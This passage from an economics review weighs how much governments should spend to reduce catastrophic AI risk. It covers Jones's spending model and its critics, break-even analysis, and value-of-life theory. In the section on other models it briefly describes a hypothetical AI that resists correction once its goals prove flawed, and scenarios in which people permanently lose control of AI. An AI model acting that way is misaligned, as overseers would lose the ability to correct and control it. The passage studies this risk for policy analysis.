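| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
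| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the budget, because less money is needed to reduce the risk. The last row adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. Jones describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life, although exactly tripling it gives about 27%.

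Jones then drew the inputs at random from the ranges above, 10 million times. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results depend heavily on the ranges he chose. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. When he included modest concern for future people, the average was 18.4%.

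### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The central result fails a check against the value of a statistical life, because the spending is about four times what the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person when annual GDP per person is $85,000. That spending lowers everyone's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, a figure Jones gives in his introduction.

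The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, about 122 years in the exact calculation, but measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. The equation therefore compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with one year of lost consumption. Solving it with these mismatched units reproduces his 15.8%.

When all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar spent in the central case buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. By a rough recalculation, the best budget would also be zero in more than four in five of the simulation runs, instead of one in three. The ten-year results in the table are still correct if the initial risk is ten times as large. A country facing a 10% risk should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, and one facing a 5% risk should spend 8.3%.

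A 1% risk can still justify spending if money reduces the risk more effectively than Jones's central case assumes. That case assumes that spending a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. At the optimistic end of his ranges, where all the risk is removable and a year's GDP removes 99% of it, the corrected model recommends spending 3.6% of GDP a year.

His more modest conclusions are also easy to test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person and breaks even if it removes 0.085 percentage points of risk, about a twelfth of the 1% risk. Jones ended his slides with a figure of $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, which he called straightforward to justify. Over ten years that costs about $3,000 for each of 330 million Americans, so it would have to remove about 0.03 points to break even. In Jones's central case it would remove only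 about 0.01 points, though a reader might well believe that a trillion dollars could remove 0.03.

### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it returns. In Jones's notation, with income set to 1, that happens when

α × φδ₀ × βV / u′(y) < 1

Jones gives three examples of changes that would each reduce optimal spending to zero: the share of the risk that spending can remove is one-fifth as large, spending is one-fifth as effective, or the initial risk is 0.1%.

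The condition also gives the lowest risk at which any spending is worthwhile. In the central case, α is 6.93, φ is 0.5 and the value of life is about 122 years of consumption, so the left side is 423 times δ₀ and reaches 1 when the risk over the decade is about 0.24%. Jones's rounded version of the formula gives 0.33%. Including all ten years of cost raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. Both are far below even the lower threshold, which is almost the same, at 0.20%, with a 20-year period. Jones's selfish person should also count the chance of dying in a smaller catastrophe, which the superforecasters thought much likelier than extinction. If such an event killed a tenth of the population, the total risk of death by 2050 would rise to about 0.1%, still too low to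 justify spending. The tournament's domain experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%, which is enough to justify spending in Jones's original model but not in the corrected one.

Someone who agrees with the superforecasters need not oppose all AI safety spending. The zero comes from the exponential formula, which limits what the first dollar can achieve. In the central case, the first $10 billion removes only about one part in 9,000 of the risk, less than a tenth of what a programme of that size would need to break even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. But early money often achieves much more than the average dollar, because it pays for the most promising work and for basic tests that nobody has run.

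Suppose instead that the elasticity stays at 0.01 at every level of spending, as in Jones's rough calculation. The first dollar is then extremely effective, so the best budget is above zero whenever there is any risk. At a risk of 1%, the best budget is about $1,000 per person, or $33 billion a year for the United States over ten years. At the superforecasters' 0.03%, it is about $1 billion a year. Nobody has data showing whether this curve or the exponential one is closer to the truth, and at low risks, whether the government should spend anything depends on the choice between them.

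### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones got the idea for the model from the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. If Americans gave up that much over a 0.3% risk, he suggests, they might reasonably spend a similar amount on a danger from AI that many experts consider at least as large.

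He adds that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was relatively short, and there is little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19 deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

The 4% loss also did not avert the danger, since the deaths happened anyway. Part of it came from people protecting themselves against a disease that was already filling hospitals, in a way that clearly reduced their own chance of catching it. Spending on AI safety offers no such assurance, and it would have to continue for years before anyone knew whether the danger was real. The pandemic shows that a rich country can absorb a loss of several per cent of GDP when people are frightened enough, but it is little evidence of what they would pay in advance. In an interview for an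 article published by Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones drew only the weaker conclusion that large sums are easy to justify when they prevent deaths.

### Objections from other economists

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari 2023), he calls the paper admirably bold and says that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem, but he questions most of its assumptions. The date on the title slide must be an error, since the paper is from 2025.

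One slide compares the rough calculation with the full model. The rough calculation uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a 1% risk, which justify spending about $1,000 per person. The full model's central case gives 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000 per person. Most of the gap comes from the model's risk formula, which implies an elasticity of 0.275 at the chosen budget, rather than 0.01. The $14,000 is also only one year's payment, and the assumed fall in risk requires ten annual payments.

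Lashkari doubts the pandemic comparison because Covid-19 had identifiable deaths and well-defined costs, while the danger from AI is more speculative and what the spending would achieve is less clear. He suggests climate change may be a closer parallel, though its trends are more predictable. He puts current US spending on preventing and limiting climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%, apparently of GDP. If so, Jones's average of 8.1% is at least six times what the country spends on climate change, a danger for which there is far better evidence.

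Lashkari also questions Jones's probabilities. Jones relies partly on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Lashkari lists reasons why such answers may mislead, including that people tend to overstate small probabilities and that the framing of a question affects the answer. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. These are good reasons to distrust the 5%. But Jones's central case uses 1%, and his simulations include probabilities as low as zero, so the objection weakens his appeal to expert opinion more than his model.

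A deeper problem is that the model treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies build AI. A rule that delayed a new system until it passed a test might cost the government almost nothing but the economy a great deal, and Jones's x doesn't include the cost to the economy. Lashkari put total AI investment at about 1% of US GDP at the time, so a safety budget of 8% of GDP would have been about eight times as large. He also asks which part of the problem private companies would leave unsolved, since that is the part a government has a reason to pay for.

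The model also gives no weight to disasters that would kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a few people seizing power. It uses the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but a government unsure of that probability might plan for the worst plausible figure instead. And it allows only one decision, although officials would learn more about the danger each year and could change course.

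Judith Chevalier, another economist, was more favourable. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) finds Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute: given what experts forecast, society should be investing significantly in reducing the danger. But she asks who would do the spending. Jones's model uses one typical person to represent everyone, whereas in practice each national government would have to act for its own citizens. A government that funded research would bear the whole cost, even though the research protected other countries too, so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

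The paper is now a chapter in an NBER book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the chapter's abstract, Jones places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade, but still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. The main results had not changed by January 2026, when Gilson reported that optimal spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across the simulations and was zero in about a third of them. In the same article, Jones said he could not give the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

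### Other models

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper they revised in April 2026, ask a related question. Jones assumes that the danger comes once and then passes. Growiec and Prettner allow it to appear long after AI has taken over important decisions, because a system with good goals at the start may resist correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. They break the probability of doom into four parts:

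p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes control of major decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ is the chance that, if they don't, it cannot be corrected later. Setting each to 50% gives a total chance of doom of about 19%. Setting the first to 20% and the others to 10% gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100. The paper uses these inputs only as illustrations, because no one has asked experts for the separate probabilities. Its definition of doom, like Ord's, also includes permanent loss of human control, so the result is not a death rate.

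They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The preference against building reverses only if the benefits of extra consumption have no limit, so that enormous wealth makes up for the chance of extinction. But the planner's willingness to pay is for reducing p(doom) to zero. It doesn't show what an additional dollar would achieve, so Parson's objection to Posner applies here too.

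Growiec and Prettner also report that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly, the AI risk is roughly 0.4% a decade. This is above the 0.24% threshold at which spending becomes justified in Jones's central case, but well below the corrected threshold of 2.4%.

In 2026, models began to measure safety spending in computing power instead of dollars. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its chips among research on stronger models (50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the company goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people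 permanently lose control of AI. In the model, a regulator can move chips from serving customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than about two months' worth of services. If most of the extra research happens early, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

Gan then asks whether the chips should come from customers or from the research that makes AI more powerful. Taking them from research delays the finished system and its benefits to customers. Customers lose little from the delay if the company cannot quickly move its research chips to them once development ends. In the main scenario, taking chips from research does less harm than taking them from customers if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the chips. Jones's model leaves out the loss from this delay, which is also relevant to Lashkari's point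 that safety spending and AI development are hard to separate.

Neither this paper nor its companion, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), calculates the best budget. In the first, the regulator starts with a fixed limit on what customers may lose. In the second, it promises both a cap on the monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months, and can be sure of keeping both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan notes that nobody has measured that productivity in terms of risk, and existing assumptions differ widely. A year of American GDP removes a quarter of the risk from AI in Jones's central case, while two months of one company's services to its customers remove about a third in Gan's scenario.

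## How much risk would the money remove?

These estimates differ so much because each depends on an assumption about how much safety spending achieves, which has less evidence behind it than any other input. The two main studies, by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, both assign this effect a number without measuring it.

Jones offers his elasticity of 0.01 only as a plausible figure. In his August 2025 slides, he multiplies the risk by the value of life and then writes, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" He answers with assumed values, and in his central case spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. His simulations allow almost any value and give each the same chance, which is a strong assumption. It implies a 50% chance that spending a year's GDP would remove at least half of the removable risk. Someone who expected most safety work to fail would put more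 weight near zero, and the best level of spending would then be zero in more of the runs.

Shulman and Thornley support their figure of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk with a thought experiment, in which the reader imagines an enormous set of worlds that match everything we know about the real one but otherwise vary. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would not fit in the chapter. The thought experiment clarifies their claim but adds no evidence for it.

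### The two assumptions on one scale

One per cent of US GDP is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026). In Jones's central case, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, and each full year's GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. Spending the first 1% of a year's GDP therefore removes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^0.01), or about 0.0035 percentage points.

| | Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | Jones, first 1% of a year's GDP |
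|---|---|---|
| Spending | $400 billion | $310 billion |
| Dangers covered | AI, pandemics, nuclear war | AI |
| Fall in risk | 0.1 points | 0.0035 points |
| Share of the starting risk removed | 5.4% | 0.35% |
| Fall in risk per $10 billion | 0.0025 points | 0.00011 points |
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 | about 11,700 |
| Cost per expected death prevented | $2.2 million | $26 million |

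Per dollar, Shulman and Thornley's package removes about 22 times as many percentage points of risk as Jones's spending. If they are right that 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, the gap is more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap arises because their package covers three dangers and so has more risk to remove, while Jones covers only one. Measured by the share of the starting risk removed, the 22-fold gap narrows to about 12-fold. Most of Shulman and Thornley's money would also go to pandemic measures, which work in fairly well-understood ways, whereas Jones doesn't specify particular measures.

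The last row of the table matters most for policy because the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million lies between the two costs. The spending easily passes a cost-benefit test on one assumption and fails it on the other, even before discounting.

### Break-even analysis

Analysts can use break-even analysis when they can't estimate a measure's benefits. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied it to a proposed rule on the documents people must show to enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. The White House required a cost-benefit analysis, but the available data and methods were not good enough to estimate the benefits of a counterterrorism rule.

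For a programme that lowers the risk of a catastrophe, the formula is:

required risk reduction = cost / (population × share killed × VSL × discount factor)

To break even, a $10 billion programme would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0007 percentage points, or 1 in 136,000. This assumes that the catastrophe would kill five in nine of 340 million Americans, or 189 million people. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the loss would be about $2,680 trillion. If the benefit arrives in ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the discount factor is 1/1.07¹⁰, or 0.508, which reduces the loss to about $1,360 trillion. Dividing $10 billion by $1,360 trillion gives the required reduction of 0.0000073.

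This is about half the reduction calculated earlier from Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, mainly because the VSL is twice as high. At a 3% discount rate, the required reduction falls to 1 in 200,000. It rises to 1 in 63,000 with the health department's low VSL of $6.6 million, and to about 1 in 24,500 if the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population. The 22-fold gap in the table matters more than any of these changes. $10 billion removes more than three times the required 0.0007 percentage points of risk at Shulman and Thornley's average rate, but less than a sixth of the required amount on Jones's curve.

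### Why a low bar proves little

The threshold of one in 136,000 is calculated from the programme's cost and the size of the disaster, not from what the programme does, so a programme could fail to meet it however easy it sounds. A $10 billion plan to repaint every data centre in the country would have the same threshold, even though it would remove no risk.

Break-even analysis helps most when people can compare the answer with experience. An article in Slate used it to estimate how many terrorist attacks would have to occur to justify the increase in American spending on domestic security. Readers have some idea how often attacks happen, so they can judge whether the answer is reasonable. Nobody has similar experience with AI catastrophe, so it is hard to tell a 1 in 136,000 reduction in its probability from a 1 in 10 million reduction.

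The risk reduction is easier to judge when it is broken into steps, because readers can dispute each one separately. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this decade. If one is on the way, suppose there is a 10% chance that the programme produces a method able to stop it, a 10% chance that nobody would otherwise have found the method in time, and a 10% chance that the company concerned uses it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, which is enough for the programme to pass the cost-benefit test. Halving any one of the probabilities would make it fail.

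Governments can also spend heavily for years without estimating how much risk the money is likely to remove. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* describes agencies that identify a possible source of harm and try to address it without making that estimate. It cites a National Research Council committee that in 2010 found no risk analysis methods at the Department of Homeland Security good enough to support the department's decisions on terrorism.

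### Average and marginal returns

A government could fund some of the measures in Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package without the others. It should keep adding measures until the next one costs more than it returns. The ratio of 1.6 for the whole package doesn't show where that point is. Suppose the more effective half of the spending produced 80% of the $646 billion benefit. That half would return $517 billion for $200 billion, a ratio of 2.6. The rest would return $129 billion for the other $200 billion, a ratio of 0.65, so the government should not fund it.

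Readers of a draft raised this objection, and Shulman and Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis would have to address it. They replied that their inputs were cautious and that each measure would pass with more reasonable ones. In the example above, using the central VSL and a 3% rate raises the weaker half's ratio to about 1.6, with the same assumed fall in risk. But if the stronger half produced 95% of the benefit, the weaker half would return only about 40 cents on the dollar, even with those inputs. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1-point fall comes from each measure, so we can't tell from their figures which case is closer to the truth.

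Measures can also overlap. If testing before release and monitoring afterwards would each catch the same dangerous system, adding up their separate effects counts one prevented disaster twice.

Diminishing returns may strengthen the case for spending on AI risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. When budgets are that small, some of the best projects may still lack money, and the next dollar may reduce risk far more than an average dollar in a programme of hundreds of billions. But the estimate is six years old, and the argument weakens as budgets grow.

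### Evidence on what safety money buys

Spending to reduce the risk of ordinary disasters has a fairly good record. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a 2016 review by Mechler, who found a median benefit-cost ratio of about 4 for such measures. But floods and earthquakes happen often enough for engineers to learn which defences hold, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. For global catastrophic risks, the paper assumes that effort would halve the man-made ones, and it acknowledges that most studies in the field rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or specialists' opinions.

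*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* calls it "pretty likely" that worthwhile measures exist, but says it is unclear how much risk current spending removes. A commenter on the post recalls someone else's estimate that $100 million could reduce existential risk by about 0.01%. That is 400 times the risk reduction per dollar in Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure if it means 0.01 percentage points, but only four times if it means one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk. The commenter says they have never seen such a calculation behind an actual grant, apart from samples with confidential details removed.

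A more careful method is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists structured questions and compare the probabilities they give. Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley cite such a study of the effect of spending. The 2022 tournament forecasts that the post uses estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but a government needs to know how a particular budget would change that likelihood. To get useful answers, researchers would need to describe a specific programme and ask about each step separately, as in the example above. They would also need to include people with nothing to gain from the money, because the specialists who know most about safety research are often the ones a larger budget would pay.

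Counting the papers or tests that the money funds would be easier than estimating how much risk it removes, but a safety method can't protect anyone until a company uses it. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing because slowing down alone would change little. A method that made a system slower or more expensive might therefore go unused, however good it was. Public money also adds nothing if it funds research that a company would have paid for anyway.

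A shortage of skilled people can also limit what money achieves. A budget of $1 billion a year would pay for 2,000 researchers at $500,000 each, including their equipment. If only 500 more qualified people were available, much of the remaining money might go to higher pay for existing researchers. Economists would treat that extra pay as a transfer from taxpayers, so the real cost to society would be less than $1 billion, but risk would also fall by less than if all 2,000 could be hired. Training more people would help, though perhaps too late for a danger expected within ten years.

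Some spending could even increase the danger. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which may speed up the development of more powerful systems. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.002 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The programme would probably help, but the expected reduction is only 0.0004 points, which is below the break-even figure. Similar doubts also remain about nuclear weapons, which have existed for about a lifetime. Shulman and Thornley recommend several nuclear measures but acknowledge that experts still disagree about the likely effects.

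### Costs outside the budget

The cost in the break-even formula should include everything people give up, whoever pays. If an agency spent $10 billion on a testing programme and AI developers spent another $30 billion complying with it, the required risk reduction would be about 1 in 34,000, four times as large as if only the agency's spending counted.

Taxes cost the economy more than they raise, because people change how they work, save and invest to avoid them. If each dollar raised cost the economy $1.25 in total, Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $500 billion, and the cautious estimate of its benefit-cost ratio would fall from 1.6 to 1.3. Shulman and Thornley count only the money spent. They discuss the burden of higher taxes, and the cures and consumer goods that very cautious regulation might delay, as objections to a much more expensive policy aimed at protecting future generations.

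Delay could easily be the largest cost. If AI would raise US growth from 2% to 10% a year and a safety rule postponed that by six months, output in the following year would be about 4% lower than otherwise, a loss of about $1.2 trillion. To offset that one year's loss, the rule would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, nearly as much as Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole package. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, the loss would still be nearly $80 billion. Grants for safety research need not cause delay, so this cost comes mainly from rules that hold back new systems.

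The 10% growth rate comes from Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, which asks what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for such growth. As Jones summarises it, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should accept a 33% risk. If extra consumption loses value faster, as in his later model of safety spending, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods and have a lot to lose by dying.

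Jones finds that if medical advances from AI also halved death rates, even people who place little value on extra consumption should accept a risk of about 25%, because they care about their total chance of dying, whatever the cause. Delaying AI would then lead to deaths as well as costing money. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of other causes over the next decade, or about 2.2 million a year. If AI could halve that number immediately, a six-month delay would lead to about 550,000 more deaths, three times as many as their package would prevent in the cautious case. Many of these people would be old, and new treatments would take years to reach patients, so the true loss from a delay would be much smaller, but a complete analysis would have to include it.

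*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post on Jones's paper, weighs that cost against what a pause might achieve. (EAs are effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources.) In the post's model, AI produces 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a six-month pause for safety work lowers the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases considered, the pause does more harm than good, losing around 0.4% of the discounted value of the future. In the best case it adds 3.27%. The pause helps only when extra consumption stays valuable as people get richer, and then only if the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Correcting a coding error in a separate calculation of the best pause length made pausing worthwhile in some cases where it had not been before. The size of the safety gain is again an assumption.

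## Does a value measured on tiny risks hold for a risk to everyone?

At a VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which is about the size of the job risks used to estimate the VSL. Many American workers could afford that. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk would cost $100,000, which Jones notes is more than a year's GDP per person. Removing a 10% risk would cost $1 million, which most people could not pay.

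The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for safety, and it holds only for changes in risk close to those economists measured. Each payment leaves a person poorer, so the next dollar is harder to give up. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* criticizes public health studies because they usually multiply the VSL by the number of deaths prevented. This treats the rate as constant, which works for small changes in risk but not for large ones.

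Jones replies that income is a yearly amount, while the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. His reply is sound if people can spread the payment over many of those years.

### The most a person would pay

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give the general equation. A person has wealth w and a probability p of dying. A(w) is the utility of having that wealth while alive, and D(w) is its utility after death, for instance as money for heirs. The most the person would pay to lower the risk by r is the sum m that leaves them exactly as well off as before:

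(p − r) × D(w − m) + (1 − p + r) × A(w − m) = p × D(w) + (1 − p) × A(w)

Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over the rest of their life, or $50,000 a year for 40 years. Let their utility be A(w) = 3 − 1/w if they live and D(w) = 0 if they die, where w is their wealth in millions of dollars, so money is worth nothing to them after death. At $2 million, being alive is worth 2.5 units of utility, and extra money adds utility at a rate of 0.25 units per million dollars. Dividing 2.5 by 0.25 gives a VSL of $10 million.

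If the person can remove the whole risk, the equation simplifies to 3 − 1/(2 − m) = 2.5 × (1 − r). The last column of the table applies if they cannot borrow or use savings and must pay the whole amount out of one year's $50,000.

| Risk removed | VSL × risk | Most they would pay from lifetime wealth | Most they would pay from one year's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $980 |
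| 1% | $100,000 | $95,200 | $33,300 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $667,000 | $47,600 |

If a person can pay over a lifetime, the straight-line figure is 5% too high for a 1% risk and 50% too high for a 10% risk. If they have only one year to pay, it is three times too high even for a 1% risk. Spreading the payments for removing a 1% risk over ten years raises the total to about $83,000, with each year's payment taking a sixth of the person's consumption.

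The exact amounts depend on the utility function. If utility instead rises with the logarithm of wealth, and the VSL is still $10 million, the person would pay $97,500 of their lifetime wealth to remove a 1% risk and $787,000 to remove a 10% risk.

The person in the table would pay $1.67 million to escape certain death, a sixth of their VSL. The gap can be even larger in estimates from real data. Hugonnier and colleagues used data on the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people and estimated a VSL of $8.4 million, but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death (cited in Martin and Pindyck 2020, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*).

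A whole society can't spread its payments over time as freely as one person can. An individual can borrow from neighbours, and a country can borrow from abroad, but the world has no outside lender. The world can cut investment for a while, but it can't buy computers or hire researchers this year with goods it will produce in 2050. For a very large emergency programme, one year's consumption is therefore a better guide than lifetime wealth to the most that can be spent.

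### The size of the danger and the size of the cut

Even when a danger is large, government spending may reduce it only slightly. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the value measured on tiny risks is scaled up in proportion, removing that whole risk is worth $1 million per person. Someone might object that nobody could pay that much, but no programme on offer would remove the whole risk.

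In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which is worth $5,500 at a VSL of $10 million. If that were the whole risk, the person in the example would pay nearly $5,500 from lifetime wealth to remove it, or about $4,950 from a single year's consumption. Both amounts exceed the package's cost of about $1,200 per person. The straight-line method is therefore only about 10% too high even on the single-year budget. This error is small compared with the 22-fold gap between the two main assumptions about what safety spending achieves.

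The error becomes serious when a calculation puts a dollar value on eliminating a large risk, or yields a recommended budget that would take a noticeable share of everyone's income. Jones accounts for this by valuing each remaining dollar of consumption more as spending rises.

### When people may die anyway

People will also pay more for a given improvement in their chances of survival when their starting risk is higher, because someone who will probably die soon has less reason to save money. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. For example, someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly all their money on a small chance of a cure.

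In the extreme case of Russian roulette, the person in the example would pay about $910,000 to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun. They would pay $1.25 million to reduce four bullets to three, although both changes lower the chance of death by one in six. In experiments, however, people tend to place a higher value on removing the last bullet.

A "high-payment" effect works in the opposite direction, because people become poorer as they buy more safety. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death. One person facing that entire 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

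In the main numerical example, a person with 50 units of wealth and a 25% chance of dying would pay 15.7 units to lower that chance to 18.75%. Utility is A(w) = 10 + 5 ln w if the person lives and D(w) = ln w if they die, so money keeps some value after death. Multiplying the risk reduction by the rate at which the person would trade money for safety at a 25% risk gives 20 units, while using the rate at a negligible risk gives 16. The high starting risk therefore adds 4 units to the estimate, and the burden of paying takes away about 4.3. An ordinary VSL ignores both effects and comes close to the right answer here only because they nearly cancel.

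A dying patient is willing to pay a lot partly because money is worth less to someone who is likely to die. But when the government pays, the money comes from taxpayers, most of whom will survive and could have used it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or what risks they would face. If everyone is equally rich, people would want the last dollar spent on each programme to remove the same amount of risk. In that case, public programmes should correct for the dead-anyway effect instead of matching what patients would pay.

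That correction disappears if an AI catastrophe threatens everybody equally, because there is no safer majority whose dollars are worth more. The effect itself is small for most forecasts of the risk. In the $2 million example, a 1% background risk raises the VSL from $10 million to $10.1 million, and a 10% risk raises it to $11.1 million.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to accept it

What a person would pay to remove a risk is limited by their wealth, but the compensation they would demand for accepting one is not. In the same example, someone who starts out safe would demand about $106,000 to take on a 1% risk of death, compared with the $95,200 they would pay to remove one. At 10%, they would demand $2.5 million but pay only $667,000. No sum would persuade them to accept the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette, because the utility of money in this function levels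 off before it can make up for that risk.

The amount people would pay to avoid a risk and the amount they would accept to bear it are nearly identical for risk reductions as small as Shulman and Thornley's. For larger risks, the choice between the two amounts depends on whether people have a right not to face the danger. Asking citizens what they would pay to stop a company from building a dangerous system assumes they have no such right. If they do, the company should have to ask what they would accept, and if the risk is high enough, they may refuse any offer.

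### Several catastrophes at once

Budget limits also connect AI spending with spending on other disasters. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, measure the benefit of preventing a disaster as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to prevent it. Their simplest example has two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents it. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one disaster if it were the only threat. If the other disaster were still going to happen, society would give up 40%, because people would expect to be poorer, which makes each unit of consumption they save worth more.

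Society would give up 40% to avert either disaster alone, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35%. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40% exceeds 35%. But after society has given up 40% to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 20 of the remaining 60 points, or 33%, which is less than the 35% it costs. Society therefore does best by preventing only one of the disasters.

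Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, which do not include AI, and warn that many of their inputs are speculative. The results depend on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. Halving a person's consumption makes their next dollar four times as valuable when η is 2, as in Jones's model, and sixteen times as valuable when η is 4.

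| Share of consumption society would give up | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Sum of the seven | 46.3% | 90.7% |
| Averting all seven together | 33.9% | 44.2% |

The benefit of averting each danger exceeds its assumed cost, which ranges from 1% to 4% of consumption, but society should not avert them all. When η is 2, it should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When η is 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Choosing the best project first and then adding the next best can also lead to the wrong combination. In one example with three disasters, the best single project is not part of the best combination.

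These interactions matter little for a package like Shulman and Thornley's, which costs about 0.13% of GDP a year, but a great deal for a budget of 8% or 16% of GDP, because spending that much on AI would make every other protection harder to afford. Many small programmes can have the same effect. If each disaster on a long list costs 1.5% of consumption to prevent, and preventing it is worth 2%, society should prevent only 17 of them when η is 2 and only six when η is 4.

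The paper also finds that halving the likelihood of a disaster is worth more than half as much as ending it. With η at 4, society would give up 30.9% of consumption to end the danger from a mega-virus and, by the paper's formula, about 21% to halve it. Analysts who assume that value rises in proportion to the risk removed will therefore undervalue the first reductions.

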